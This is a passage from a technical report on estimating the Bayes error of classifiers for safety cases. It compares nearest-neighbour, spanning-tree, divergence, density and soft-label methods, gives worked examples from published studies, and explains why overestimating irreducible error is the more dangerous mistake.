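The usual assumptions about densities are stronger than "well-behaved" suggests. Noshad, Xu and Hero (2019), in *Learning to Benchmark*, require the density of each class (its relative frequency at each input) to stay between two positive limits and to change gradually. Taken literally, this means every input could belong to either class, which already makes the Bayes error greater than zero. Noshad and colleagues suspect that their method would work under weaker conditions, but have not proved it. The densities must also have at least as many derivatives as the input has dimensions for the method to reach its fastest convergence rate, and even a small colour photograph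 has about 3,000 dimensions.

An estimate of the Bayes error can depend mostly on the assumed shape of the distributions. Suppose that two equally common classes differ on one measurement, with averages four standard deviations apart. If both classes follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the Bayes error is 2.3%. Other shapes give different errors, even with the same averages and standard deviations. If each class takes only two values, one standard deviation either side of its average, the classes never overlap and the Bayes error is zero. *Bounds on the Bayes Error Given Moments* (Frigyik and Gupta, 2011) has a formula that gives 10% for a case in which a fifth of each class sits exactly halfway between the two averages.

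Repeated labels add information that an ordinary dataset lacks. If two independent labels for the same input disagree, the input does not determine its label. Two independent labels for an input x disagree with probability 2η(x)(1 − η(x)), which is at most twice the Bayes error at x, so half the overall disagreement rate is a lower bound on the overall Bayes error. In the warehouse example, independent labels would disagree on 5.3% of cases, giving a lower bound of about 2.7%, while the true Bayes error is 3.5%.

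Such labels are hard to obtain. A person either was or was not in the vehicle's path, and nobody can rerun the event to get a second outcome. Several annotators can label the same recording, but their disagreements measure how hard the recording is to interpret, which may have little to do with how much information the sensor reading contains about whether a person was there.

If the exact posterior probabilities η(x) were available, slow convergence would no longer be a concern. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) proposes averaging min(η(x), 1 − η(x)) over the sample and proves that the result is correct on average. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives a bound under which 10,000 such probabilities would be enough to estimate the Bayes error to within 0.7 percentage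 points with 95% confidence, for any two-class population. With noisy probabilities, the estimate is generally biased.

Ushio and colleagues require only scores in the right order, plus one ordinary label per input, instead of exact probabilities. But one label per input cannot confirm that the order is right, for the same reason that it cannot rule out a fixed rule.

### Why an overestimate is the more dangerous mistake

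Overestimating the irreducible error is worse for safety than underestimating it, which mainly wastes engineers' time. An overestimate makes fixable failures look unavoidable, so the developer stops looking for defects and the reviewer has no reason to ask for more work.

An estimate of the Bayes error can still be too high when the model behind it is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Ushio and colleagues give the example of two equally common classes that never overlap. A model that assigns every input a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, because half of the inputs belong to each class. Using its outputs as posterior probabilities gives an estimated Bayes error of 50%, although the true value is zero.

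The same study describes an overestimate on real data. Ushio and colleagues used labels from about 50 people per image to estimate the Bayes error for separating animals from other objects in the CIFAR-10 photographs. The estimate was higher than the 0.05% test error of an existing image-recognition network. They attribute this to the people having judged shrunken images, whereas the original labels in effect described the full-size ones.

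Here a strong model revealed the mistake, because its error rate is an upper bound on the irreducible error rate. A developer whose best model had an error rate of 5% would have seen no contradiction. The check is weakest on new or difficult tasks, where nobody has yet built a good model and a developer is most likely to argue that the remaining errors are unavoidable.

A claim of irreducibility should therefore rest on the lower end of the range for the Bayes error, not on the best single estimate. If the range is 2.0% to 4.6% and the model's true error rate is 5%, the author should assume that up to 3.0 percentage points are fixable. If the author cannot defend any of the assumptions in the table and the inputs do not repeat, the lower end is zero and the author should treat the whole 5% as potentially fixable.

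Underestimating the Bayes error can also be dangerous if approval depends on a promised improvement. Suppose an operator accepts a 5% error rate for six months because the developer expects the next version to reach 3%. If the Bayes error is 3.5%, the developer cannot keep that promise, and people will have been exposed to the extra risk because the operator relied on it. A low estimate of the Bayes error is not enough to support such a promise. Only a model that already meets the target on a large enough test set can prove, without assumptions about the population, that the target is achievable.

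## Estimating the limit from nearest neighbours

When two nearly identical inputs have different labels, the input may not contain enough information to determine the label. The nearest-neighbour method counts how often this happens and converts the count into lower and upper bounds on the Bayes error. It depends on the assumption that η(x) changes slowly between similar inputs.

### From neighbouring labels to bounds

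The basic procedure has four steps.

1. Split the labelled examples into a large reference set and a smaller test set. Keep all frames from one recording in the same set, because otherwise a frame's nearest neighbour may be a near-copy showing the same event.
2. Choose a measure of distance between inputs, such as the straight-line distance between their pixel values, and find the reference example closest to each test example.
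3. Copy the neighbour's label to the test example, and record how often the copied label is wrong. This rate is the one-neighbour error.
4. Convert the one-neighbour error into bounds on the Bayes error.

Cover and Hart worked out the conversion in 1967. Suppose there are two classes, and the nearest neighbour of a test input x is x′. Their labels differ with probability

η(x)(1 − η(x′)) + (1 − η(x))η(x′).

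As the reference set grows, x′ gets closer to x and η(x′) approaches η(x), so this probability approaches 2η(x)(1 − η(x)). The one-neighbour error, averaged over all inputs, approaches E[2η(1 − η)]. Cover and Hart's proof needed some continuity conditions, but *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) gives two short proofs that hold for every population.

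To relate this limit to the Bayes error, let m be the smaller of η and 1 − η at a given input. The average of m is the Bayes error, B, and 2η(1 − η) equals 2m(1 − m). Since m is never above 0.5, 2m(1 − m) is never below m, so the limiting one-neighbour error, N, is at least B. The curve 2m(1 − m) also bends downwards, which means that its average cannot exceed its value at the average m. Therefore N is at most 2B(1 − B). Solving for B gives

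(1 − √(1 − 2N))/2 ≤ B ≤ N.

A one-neighbour error of 8% gives a lower bound of (1 − √0.84)/2 = 4.2%, so the Bayes error lies between 4.2% and 8%. Either end can be the true value. If every input has the same 4.2% chance of carrying its less likely label, the Bayes error is 4.2%, and two labels for the same input differ 8% of the time. They also differ 8% of the time if 16% of inputs have coin-toss labels and the rest have certain labels, but then the Bayes error is 8%. More data will not narrow this interval, because both cases have the same limiting one-neighbour error.

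With C classes, two labels for the same input are most likely to differ when the less likely classes share the remaining probability equally. The same reasoning then gives

B ≥ N / (1 + √(1 − CN/(C − 1))).

With ten classes and a one-neighbour error of 8%, the lower bound is 4.1% instead of 4.2%, so the number of classes hardly matters at low error rates. Sampling error matters more. If the 8% came from 80 errors in 1,000 test cases, the 95% interval for the one-neighbour error is about 6.4% to 9.9%, which widens the bounds to 3.3% and 9.9%.

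### More neighbours and leave-one-out testing

A majority vote among the k nearest examples can narrow the interval, because it averages out some of the chance in individual labels. For two classes and k of at least 3, the limiting error of the vote is at most 1 + 1/√k times the Bayes error. Dividing the vote's error by this factor gives a lower bound. Devroye also proved a sharper factor for odd k of 5 or more, which is 1 + a, where

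a = 0.34√k/(k − 3.25) × (1 + 0.975/√(k − 3)).

This improves on the simpler factor when k is 7 or more. The table applies the smaller of the two factors to the warehouse sensor, where the true Bayes error is 3.5% and each vote can use earlier cases with exactly the same reading.

| Neighbours | Limiting error (upper bound) | Divide by | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | one-neighbour formula | 2.7% |
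| 5 | 3.8% | 1.45 | 2.6% |
| 11 | 3.6% | 1.20 | 3.0% |
| 101 | 3.5% | 1.04 | 3.4% |

With camera images, the 101st neighbour may look much less like the test image than the first does, so a large k needs far more data. There is also less theory for more than two classes. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee*, knew of no comparably strong bound for that case, so they also used the one-neighbour formula for larger k. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the resulting lower bound became less informative as k rose from 1 to 9.

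A developer with few labelled examples can use leave-one-out testing, which compares each example with all the others and so needs no separate test set. *Distribution free inequalities for the deleted and holdout error estimates* (Devroye and Wagner, 1979) cites a guarantee for this method that holds for every population. With 10,000 examples and one neighbour, the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the estimate and the true one-neighbour error is at most about 2.5 percentage points. The guarantee applies to the error at the present sample size, and that error may still be far from its limit. The software must exclude each example from its own list of neighbours. Otherwise every example is its own nearest neighbour, and the measured error is zero whatever the population.

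### When the neighbours are too far away

The lower bound holds only for the limiting error. With a finite reference set, the nearest neighbour is some distance away, so its label is less informative, which usually adds disagreements. *Maximum Margin Multiclass Nearest Neighbors* (2014) shows that the one-neighbour error exceeds its limit by at most the average distance to the neighbour multiplied by the fastest rate at which the class probabilities change with distance.

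Suppose the Bayes error is 3% and the limiting one-neighbour error is 4%, so the correct interval is 2.0% to 4.0%. If sparse data raise the measured error to 8%, the calculated interval becomes 4.2% to 8% and no longer contains the true value. The 8% is still a valid upper bound, because any classifier's true error rate is at least the Bayes error. But the lower bound of 4.2% is too high, and overstating the irreducible error is more dangerous than understating it.

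In the worst case, the distance carries no information about the label, so each neighbour is effectively a random example. If hazards are present in 5% of cases, a case and its nearest neighbour will have different labels 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the time. The formula then gives a lower bound of 5%, even if the true Bayes error is zero. A lower bound close to the frequency of the rarer class may therefore show only that the developer chose a poor distance.

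The data needed grows very quickly with the number of measurements in each input. Halving the typical distance to the nearest neighbour takes about twice as many examples with one measurement, a thousand times as many with ten, and a million times as many with twenty. In simulations, *Bayes Error Rate Estimation* (2025) needed at least 1,000 examples per class to reach its target precision, and 2,500 per class with only four measurements.

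Developers can check for this problem by repeating the estimate with an eighth, a quarter and a half of the reference set. If the error is still falling at full size, the neighbours are too far away for the lower bound to hold. If the error has levelled off, the result is more reassuring but does not prove the error has reached its limit, as the earlier example of a fixed table of labels showed.

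A falling error curve is hard to extend reliably to an unlimited sample. Snapp and Xu proposed a method that assumes smooth class densities, but Renggli and colleagues point out that the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A simpler method fits a straight line to the logarithm of the error against the logarithm of the sample size. Suppose that doubling the reference set from 5,000 to 10,000 examples cuts the error from 10% to 8%. The line predicts 6.4% at 20,000 examples and 0.9% at about 10 million. The predicted error keeps falling towards zero whatever the Bayes error is, so the method is useful only for predicting the effect of a modest amount of extra data.

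### Choosing a distance and an embedding

*Bayes, not Naïve* (Cherubin, 2017) uses the Cover and Hart bound to assess defences against website fingerprinting, in which an eavesdropper guesses from encrypted traffic which site someone is visiting. A high Bayes error means that no eavesdropper can guess reliably. Cherubin notes that the bound's guarantee holds for any ordinary distance measure, but it holds only in the limit of unlimited data. With too little data, the method could overestimate the Bayes error and make a weak defence look strong.

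In practice, the choice of distance measure matters a great deal. A photograph can be far from a slightly shifted copy of itself when distance is measured pixel by pixel. Developers therefore usually compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained network computes from each input. A good embedding places inputs with similar meanings close together, so the one-neighbour error approaches its limit with less data.

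However, an embedding can raise the Bayes error, as any other processing can. *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (Rimanic, Renggli and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of replacing each number with its absolute value. If one class consists of negative numbers and the other of the matching positive numbers, the Bayes error rises from zero to 50%. Similarly, a network trained on one task may discard details that another task needs. If the lowest possible error is 1% from the full camera image but 4% from its embedding, the method can give a lower bound of 4% even with unlimited data.

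Rimanic and colleagues also prove how the loss of information trades off against faster convergence. For two classes, the error of a k-neighbour vote on an embedding exceeds the Bayes error of the original inputs by at most a quantity that grows in proportion to

1/√k + L(k/n)^(1/d) + ε^(1/4).

Here n is the number of reference examples and d is the number of values in the embedding. L and ε describe a simple function that predicts η from the embedding. L is the fastest rate at which its prediction can change, and ε is its average squared error. The first term comes from chance in the vote, the second from the distance to the neighbours and the third from information that the embedding has lost or that the simple function cannot recover. For a fixed k, more data reduces only the second term. With unlimited data it would be better to use the original inputs, but with limited data an embedding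 can reduce the second term by more than it adds to the third.

A short embedding is not necessarily a good one. On a set of Yelp reviews, Rimanic and colleagues found very different nearest-neighbour errors for embeddings of the same length. A better guide than length is L, which measures how sharply the predicted probability has to change between nearby points. The developer should also use a network that has not been trained on the labels in the study. A network trained on them may have learned to group those examples by label, which would make the error look too low.

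*Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (Gottschling, Gawlikowski and Caprio, 2026) avoids relying on a limit by having the engineer set a tolerance, for example from a sensor's known measurement noise. The method treats inputs within the tolerance as potentially indistinguishable and calculates an average disagreement, K, between their possible labels. The lowest achievable error then lies between K/2 and K. This result requires no assumption about sampling, but it applies to a dataset constructed from the observed examples, not to the population. It also depends on the tolerance. If the tolerance is too wide, the method will treat distinguishable inputs as ambiguous.

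### Snoopy: taking the minimum over many embeddings

*Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) describes Snoopy, a system that estimates whether a target accuracy is achievable before anyone trains a full model. The user supplies a labelled dataset and a target accuracy. Snoopy measures the one-neighbour error with each of a large collection of embeddings, converts each error using the many-class formula, and takes the smallest result as its estimate of the Bayes error. It reports "realistic" if this estimate is no higher than the error rate the target allows, and "unrealistic" otherwise. If the converted errors for three embeddings were 7%, 6% and 4.5%, a target of 95% accuracy would be realistic and one of 96% would not.

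Snoopy takes the minimum because information loss and distant neighbours both raise an estimate, while the conversion formula lowers it. If the combined increase is at least as large as the decrease for every embedding, no estimate is below the Bayes error and the smallest is the closest. Nobody can check this condition directly, because it depends on the unknown population. If it fails, Snoopy's estimate is too low. Apart from sampling error, the estimate is still at least half the Bayes error, because the formula starts from an error rate no lower than the Bayes error and at most halves it.

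Renggli and colleagues tested Snoopy on six standard image and text datasets, both unaltered and with 20% or 40% of the labels replaced by random ones. The true Bayes errors were unknown, so they compared Snoopy's estimates with the best published error rates, adjusted for the added noise. Snoopy's estimates were often closer to these rates than those from a simple classifier trained on the same embeddings or from AutoKeras, a tool that searches for a good model automatically. The simple classifier did slightly better on two sets of film reviews. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, Snoopy took about 16 minutes on one graphics processor, while training a single version of a strong image model took almost ten hours.

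No single embedding was best throughout. Two language embeddings were compared on two sets of film reviews, and each did better on one set. Using the worse embedding doubled the gap between the estimate and the best published error on the first set and made it 1.5 times as large on the second.

The experiments also show that predictions about extra data stop being useful when they far exceed the size of the training set. For CIFAR-100 with 40% label noise, Snoopy's straight-line method predicted that fewer than 10,000 extra examples would be enough for 50% accuracy. For targets equal to the noise level, it predicted more than 16 million examples in one case and 84 million in another. Renggli and colleagues do not trust the two larger figures, because the training set had only 50,000 examples.

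These results are good evidence that Snoopy can detect noisy labels. They are weaker evidence about ambiguity caused by missing information, such as a person hidden behind a rack, because most of the datasets had very low error rates before the researchers added noise. Renggli and colleagues leave noisy and incomplete inputs to future work.

Renggli and colleagues were most concerned about Snoopy giving a false "realistic", which would lead a team to spend money on a hopeless project. For a safety case, a false "unrealistic" is worse, because it overestimates the irreducible error. They attribute such mistakes to unrepresentative data or to embeddings that discard information. In a safety case, "unrealistic" is therefore a reason to try more data and other embeddings, not proof that the remaining errors are unavoidable.

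### DataEval: checking an accuracy requirement

The Python library DataEval provides similar estimates for engineers who test image datasets. Its guide *Bayes Error Rate* uses the example of checking whether an 80% accuracy requirement is achievable with the available images. Users can choose a nearest-neighbour estimate, with five neighbours as the recommended default, or an estimate that links nearby examples in a spanning tree and counts the links between different classes. A newer guide, *Performance Limits*, adds a learning curve for estimating how many examples a target accuracy would require.

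DataEval's *Bayes Error Rate Estimation Tutorial* shows how such a check can mislead. It tests whether 99% accuracy is possible on 6,000 images of the handwritten digits 1, 4 and 9 from the MNIST dataset. The spanning-tree method, applied to the raw pixels, returns 2.28%. The tutorial concludes that accuracy cannot exceed about 97.7%, so the 99% requirement is out of reach.

However, the 2.28% is an upper bound on the Bayes error, so it cannot rule out a lower error rate. The lower bound, which is about 1.15% by the many-class formula, would also have wrongly ruled out 99% accuracy. Renggli and colleagues list a published model with an error rate of 0.16% on all ten digits, or 16 mistakes in 10,000 test images. Even if all 16 were on the roughly 3,100 images of a 1, 4 or 9, the error rate for those digits would be about 0.5%. So 99% accuracy is achievable, and the most likely reason for the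 wrong answer is that 6,000 examples are too few for raw images of 784 pixels.

The tutorial then merges the 4s and 9s into a single class, "not 1". The estimate falls to 0.53%, with a lower bound of 0.27%, and the tutorial concludes that the new task meets the requirement. But the merged classifier no longer distinguishes 4s from 9s, so the change is acceptable only if nobody who relies on the system needs that distinction.

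### Signs of failure

Several of these problems leave visible signs.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The error keeps falling as the reference set grows | Neighbours are too far away | Collect more data or try other embeddings before claiming a lower bound |
| A model's error on a large test set is below the lower bound | Distant neighbours or lost information | Reject the lower bound |
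| The lower bound is close to the frequency of the rarer class | The distance carries little information about the label | Change the distance or the embedding |
| Different embeddings give very different results | Some lose information or need more data | Report the whole range, and do not rely on the higher figures |
| The error is almost zero on a task that people find hard | Examples matched with themselves or with copies, or an embedding trained on the same labels | Remove the copies and use a network trained on other data |

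Inspecting the pairs of neighbours whose labels differ also helps. Suppose 80 of 1,000 test images disagree with their neighbours, and in 50 of these pairs a reviewer can see the detail that explains the difference, such as a boot visible below a shelf in only one of the images. Those 50 disagreements are evidence of a poor distance, not of ambiguous images. Counting only the remaining 30, or 3% of the test images, would reduce the lower bound from 4.2% to about 1.5%. This correction is rough, and 1.5% may still be too high, because a model may be able to use details the reviewer missed.

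## Estimating the limit from divergences and densities

Nearest-neighbour methods compare individual examples, but a developer can also compare the distributions of whole classes, because the Bayes error depends on how much they overlap. A divergence measures how different two probability distributions are. It is zero when they are identical and rises as they separate, so a high divergence between two equally common classes goes with a low Bayes error.

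Suppose two classes occur with frequencies p and q, and let f(x) and g(x) be their densities, meaning how common the input x is within each class. Then

Bayes error = ∫ min(p f(x), q g(x)) dx.

This is the same quantity as E[min(η, 1 − η)], written in terms of the classes. The minimum has a sharp corner where the two classes are equally likely, which makes the integral hard to estimate. Most divergence methods therefore replace the minimum with a smoother function that is at least as large everywhere, and use it to derive upper and lower bounds.

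### The Bhattacharyya bounds

The smaller of two numbers a and b is never above their geometric mean, √(ab). Replacing the minimum with the geometric mean gives the Bhattacharyya coefficient,

BC = 2∫ √(p f(x) × q g(x)) dx,

which is 0 when the classes never overlap and 1 when every label is a fair coin toss. The bounds are

(1 − √(1 − BC²))/2 ≤ Bayes error ≤ BC/2.

For two equally common classes that follow normal distributions with variance 1 and means δ apart, BC is e^(−δ²/8). If the means are 2 apart, BC is 0.607, which puts the Bayes error between 10.2% and 30.3%. The true value is 15.9%. More data can't narrow this interval, because the calculation already uses the exact densities. Moon, Delouille and Hero (2015), in *Meta Learning of Bounds on the Bayes Classifier Error*, describe the more general Chernoff bound. It replaces the geometric mean with a^α b^(1−α) and uses the α that gives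 the lowest upper bound. In this example the best α is one half, so the Chernoff bound is also 30.3%.

The Bhattacharyya bounds are even wider when hazards are rare. For the warehouse sensor, they are 1.8% and 13.2%, while the true Bayes error is 3.5%. The upper bound is high mainly because nine-tenths of all readings are low. A low reading has a hazard probability of 0.01, so it adds only 0.01 to the average that gives the Bayes error, but it adds about 0.10, the geometric mean of 0.01 and 0.99, to the average that gives the upper bound.

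Engineers like these bounds because BC has a short formula for many common distributions, so they need to estimate only averages and variances. The result then depends, sometimes heavily, on the assumed shape of the distributions, as in the earlier example of two classes four standard deviations apart. An engineer who knows the densities does not need bounds, because a computer can draw a million inputs and average min(η, 1 − η) over them. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025), in *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, used about a million draws this way to find the true Bayes error of each of their artificial test problems.

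### The Henze-Penrose bounds and the spanning tree

Berisha, Wisler and colleagues (2014), in *Empirically Estimable Classification Bounds Based on a Nonparametric Divergence Measure*, replace the minimum with 2η(1 − η) instead of the geometric mean. Their bounds use the quantity

D = E[(2η − 1)²],

which equals a measure called the Henze-Penrose divergence when the classes are equally common. D is 0 if every label is a fair coin toss and 1 if every input determines its label. The bounds are

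(1 − √D)/2 ≤ Bayes error ≤ (1 − D)/2.

For the two normal distributions, D is 0.55 and the interval shrinks from 10.2%–30.3% to 12.9%–22.5%. For the warehouse sensor, it shrinks from 1.8%–13.2% to 2.7%–5.3%. Berisha and colleagues prove that the Henze-Penrose bounds are at least as tight as the Bhattacharyya bounds for equally common classes. The upper bound is at least as tight for any class frequencies, because 2η(1 − η) never exceeds √(η(1 − η)). A similar argument covers the lower bound.

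The main attraction is that a developer can estimate D without estimating either density.

1. Pool the labelled examples of both classes, in the proportions in which the classes occur in operation.
2. Build a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the examples, directly or through one another.
3. Count the links that join examples of different classes.
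4. Divide the count by the total number of examples. The result is the upper bound, and 1 minus twice the result is the estimate of D.

With 1,000 examples of each class and 100 links between classes, the upper bound is 100/2,000 = 5.0%. D is 0.90, so the lower bound is (1 − √0.90)/2 = 2.6%.

As the sample grows, the spanning tree's links become so short that linked examples are nearly identical, and the share of links between classes approaches E[2η(1 − η)], the same limit as the one-neighbour error. The formula for the lower bound is also the same, so with unlimited data the spanning tree and the Cover and Hart method give the same interval, and their agreement is not independent confirmation. The tree also shares the main weakness of Cover and Hart's method, which is that distant neighbours push the lower bound up.

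This happened in a test by Berisha and colleagues on two normal distributions with eight measurements per input and a true Bayes error of 10.0%. The exact upper bound is 14.6%, but their estimates of it averaged 18.2% from 100 examples and 16.5% from 1,000. An upper bound of 18.2% converts to a lower bound of 10.1%, slightly above the true error. On a second pair of distributions, with a true Bayes error of 1.90%, the estimated upper bound from 1,000 examples averaged 1.94% and varied by about 0.29 points between simulations, so many of the individual "upper bounds" must have been below the true error.

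*Fast Meta-Learning for Adaptive Hierarchical Classifier Design* (2017) averages the two bounds to get a single estimate. The average is too high in both examples above, at 17.7% instead of 15.9% for the normal distributions and 4.0% instead of 3.5% for the warehouse sensor. A safety case should therefore use the lower bound, not the average.

### Two mistakes in preparing the data

The spanning tree is unique only if no two distances are equal. This is a safe assumption for continuous measurements but not for the warehouse sensor, which has three possible readings. Suppose the sample contains 8,000 middle readings, 1,600 of them with a person present. All 8,000 are at distance zero from one another, so any way of linking them is equally short. A program that links the 1,600 hazards first and then the other 6,400 examples will count one link between classes, but another arrangement has 7,999.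 The correct count is about 2,560. Adding a tiny random number to each reading solves the problem, although with only three readings it is simpler to count the hazards for each one.

The other mistake is to use the wrong class proportions. Developers often collect equal numbers of hazardous and safe examples because hazards are rare and examples of them are valuable. The tree then bounds the Bayes error for a population in which half of all cases are hazardous. For the warehouse sensor, that error is 16.7%, almost five times the true 3.5%. To get a valid result from the tree, the developer would have to discard hazardous examples until the proportions matched those in operation.

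### More than two classes

An earlier approach built a separate tree for each pair of classes and added up the results. This is slow, since a task with 100 classes has 4,950 pairs, and the total can exceed 100% because it counts the same ambiguous input in several pairs. Yasaei Sekeh, Oselio and Hero (2018), in *Learning to Bound the Multi-class Bayes Error*, instead build one tree from all the examples. The share of its links that join different classes is the upper bound on the Bayes error, and the many-class nearest-neighbour formula converts it to a lower bound. They prove that the single-tree bounds are at least as tight as the pairwise ones. In one simulation with many classes, the gap between the upper bound and the true error was more than 120 times smaller with the single tree.

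They also applied the method to the MNIST handwritten digits, after compressing each image to a few numbers. With 32 numbers per image, the lower and upper bounds were 2.0% and 4.0%, and a vote among three nearest neighbours had a test error of 2.6%. The 2.0% could be a limit only for the compressed images, because published models have far lower error on the full images.

In all eight compressed versions that Yasaei Sekeh and colleagues tested, at least one simple classifier had a test error below the tree's upper bound. A developer who already has a reasonable model will therefore learn little from the upper bound and needs the tree only for the lower bound.

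### How fast the tree's estimate improves

In *Convergence Rates for Empirical Estimation of Binary Classification Bounds*, Yasaei Sekeh, Noshad and colleagues (2018) prove an upper bound on the tree's average error, provided that the densities are smooth enough. For the smoothest densities the theorem covers, the bound shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/(2d)), where N is the number of examples and d the number of measurements in each input. Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data with two measurements and about 65,000 times as much with eight. In simulations with normal distributions and two, four or eight measurements, the actual error fell faster than the bound.

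The theorem also implies that the estimate's random variation between samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, whatever the number of dimensions. In high dimensions, estimates from different halves of a dataset can therefore agree closely and still be wrong by the same large amount. An engineer who reports only the variation between repeated samples would make the estimate look far more accurate than it is.

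*A Dimension-Independent discriminant between distributions* (2018) replaces the tree with a matching, which pairs the examples so that the total distance within pairs is as small as possible. The share of pairs with different labels again estimates the Henze-Penrose divergence. Despite the title, a large number of measurements per example is still a concern for a developer with few examples, because the two members of a pair also lie further apart as that number grows.

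### Estimating the Bayes error itself

Even with unlimited data, the Henze-Penrose bounds can differ by a factor of almost two. Noshad and colleagues avoid this gap by keeping the minimum and estimating the Bayes error directly. They show that it can be written using a divergence of a general type called an f-divergence, which is an average of some function of the density ratio U(x) = f(x)/g(x). Their formula simplifies to

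Bayes error = average of min(p U(x), q) over examples x of the class with density g.

To estimate U at an example, the developer counts the examples of each class within a fixed radius of it. If the developer has equally many examples of both classes, and there are 3 hazards and 12 safe cases within that radius of a "no hazard" example, U is about 3/12 = 0.25. If the two classes are also equally common, this example contributes min(0.5 × 0.25, 0.5) = 0.125 to the average.

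The class frequencies p and q enter the formula separately from the ratio. A developer with equal numbers of hazardous and safe examples can therefore use the frequencies expected in operation without discarding any data. If hazards make up 3.5% of cases, the same example contributes about 0.009.

The estimate depends heavily on the radius of the balls. If every ball contains the whole sample, every ratio is 1 and the estimate is the frequency of the rarer class. As the balls shrink until most contain only the example at their centre, the estimate falls towards zero. If the densities change at a limited rate, the error at the best radius shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/(d+1)), so halving it with ten measurements per example takes about 2,000 times as much data.

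Noshad and colleagues improve on this rate by combining estimates from several radii. Suppose the true ratio is 0.20 and the error is proportional to the radius, so that a radius of 1 gives 0.23 and a radius of 2 gives 0.26. Doubling the first estimate and subtracting the second cancels the error, giving 0.46 − 0.26 = 0.20. In general the error also depends on higher powers of the radius, and cancelling the first d powers requires more than d radii. The overall error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so four times as much data halves it, however many measurements there are.

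This faster rate requires the densities to have at least as many derivatives as there are measurements. The weights can also magnify chance errors in the counts. With ten measurements and eleven equally spaced radii, the weights that cancel the error are as large as 462. Noshad and colleagues instead space the radii using Chebyshev polynomials, which keeps every weight below 2 in this case. However, this puts some radii very close to zero, where a ball may contain no other examples.

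They tested the method on MNIST and estimated a Bayes error of 0.14%, when the best published network they listed had an error rate of 0.21%. The estimate is plausible, but it is weak evidence that the method works on images, because nobody knows the true Bayes error of MNIST and the theory would require densities with 784 derivatives. Renggli and colleagues later listed a model with an error rate of 0.13%. The difference of one image in 10,000 could easily be chance, but the estimate is too close to the best models' error rates to justify calling their remaining errors irreducible.

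Noshad and colleagues also suggest using the estimate to decide when to stop training or collecting data. In one three-class simulation, they judged that a developer could stop adding examples at around 500, when the network's error came within the estimate's confidence interval. A safety case should not rely on this rule alone, because an estimate that is too high would lead developers to stop too early.

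Even a better formula still needs good density estimates. Moon and colleagues tested a lower bound that, with exact densities, would be within 0.14 percentage points of the Bayes error. With estimated densities and more than one measurement, it was far from tight when the Bayes error was high. They also tried two algebraically identical formulas for the Henze-Penrose bounds, and only one gave accurate estimates, because small errors in the densities affected them differently.

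### Kernel density estimation

A more direct approach is to estimate each class's density and insert both into the formula for the Bayes error. Kernel density estimation replaces every example with a small smooth bump, usually a normal distribution, and adds up the bumps of each class. The developer has to choose the width of the bumps. Narrow bumps make the estimated density spiky, and wide ones blur the classes together.

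With many measurements, the method usually underestimates the Bayes error. Wheat and colleagues trace this to scoring each example against a density that includes the example's own bump. If the nearest other example is five bump widths away, its bump has fallen to about four millionths of its peak height at the example being scored, while the example's own bump is at full height. The example therefore appears almost certain to belong to its own class, whatever the true probability. If this happens to every example, the estimated Bayes error is close to zero.

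Wheat and colleagues measured the effect on artificial problems with 2,500 examples per class and true Bayes errors from 1% to 49%. The best kernel estimate had a root-mean-square error of 1.6 percentage points with two measurements. With ten, the error was 28 points, about the same as always estimating a Bayes error of zero.

Leaving each example out of its own density helps. Wheat and colleagues built a new estimator that does this and also adapts the bump width automatically. Its typical error was 5.3 points with ten measurements, but with two it was 5.7 points, worse than the ordinary method, and more data did not correct this.

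### Choosing a method

| Method | Main assumption | What the developer chooses | More than two classes | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharyya with a fitted distribution | The chosen shape is right | The shape | Pair by pair | Either direction if the shape is wrong |
| Spanning tree | Smooth densities, no equal distances | The distance or embedding | One tree for all classes | Too high when neighbours are far apart |
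| Noshad and colleagues' ball method | Very smooth densities that are never zero | The radii and limits on the densities | Yes, but the result depends on the order of the classes | Either direction, depending on the radii |
| Kernel densities | Smooth densities | The bump width | Yes | Too low with many measurements |

Some of these methods require too much computation for large datasets. Fitting a distribution is almost instant, but straightforward versions of the others compare every pair of examples, and 50,000 examples form about 1.25 billion pairs. Renggli and colleagues limited each run to 24 hours and 45 gigabytes of memory, and they report no spanning-tree result for their largest dataset, a set of Yelp reviews with 50,000 test examples.

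For images and text, nearest neighbours are usually the better choice. Renggli and colleagues scored lower bounds on a scale where 0 is ideal and random guessing scores 1. On the CIFAR-100 photographs, the one-neighbour method scored 0.14, the spanning tree 0.20 and kernel densities 0.31, each with its best embedding and settings. Neither the tree nor the one-neighbour method needs tuning beyond the choice of distance. In simulations by Wheat and colleagues, the tree's lower bound was often above the true Bayes error when inputs had many measurements.

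Direct estimation is more useful when each input is a few continuous measurements and the developer needs a narrower answer than the Henze-Penrose bounds give. It also suits projects whose data have different class frequencies from those in operation. For example, a team monitoring motors with three vibration measurements might have 5,000 recordings of healthy motors and 5,000 of faulty ones, although only 2% of motors in service are faulty. The ball method can use all 10,000 recordings and insert frequencies of 98% and 2%, whereas the spanning tree could use only about 100 of the faulty ones.

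The team could still build the tree from that smaller sample as a check. If the direct estimate falls outside the tree's bounds by more than chance would explain, at least one of the two is wrong, and neither should support a claim that errors are irreducible. With more than two classes, the team can also repeat the ball method with the classes in a different order. The order would make no difference with unlimited data, so a large change in the result means the sample is too small.

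## Estimating the limit from repeated labels

Nearest-neighbour and density methods both struggle when an input consists of thousands of numbers. A developer who can get several independent labels for the same input doesn't need to estimate distances or densities, because the differences between those labels show how uncertain the label is. However, the labels have to follow the true posterior probabilities, and people's opinions often do not.

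### Averaging the smaller probability

A soft label gives a probability for each class instead of a single answer. For two classes, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues propose a simple estimator in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*:

estimated Bayes error = average of min(c, 1 − c) over the sample,

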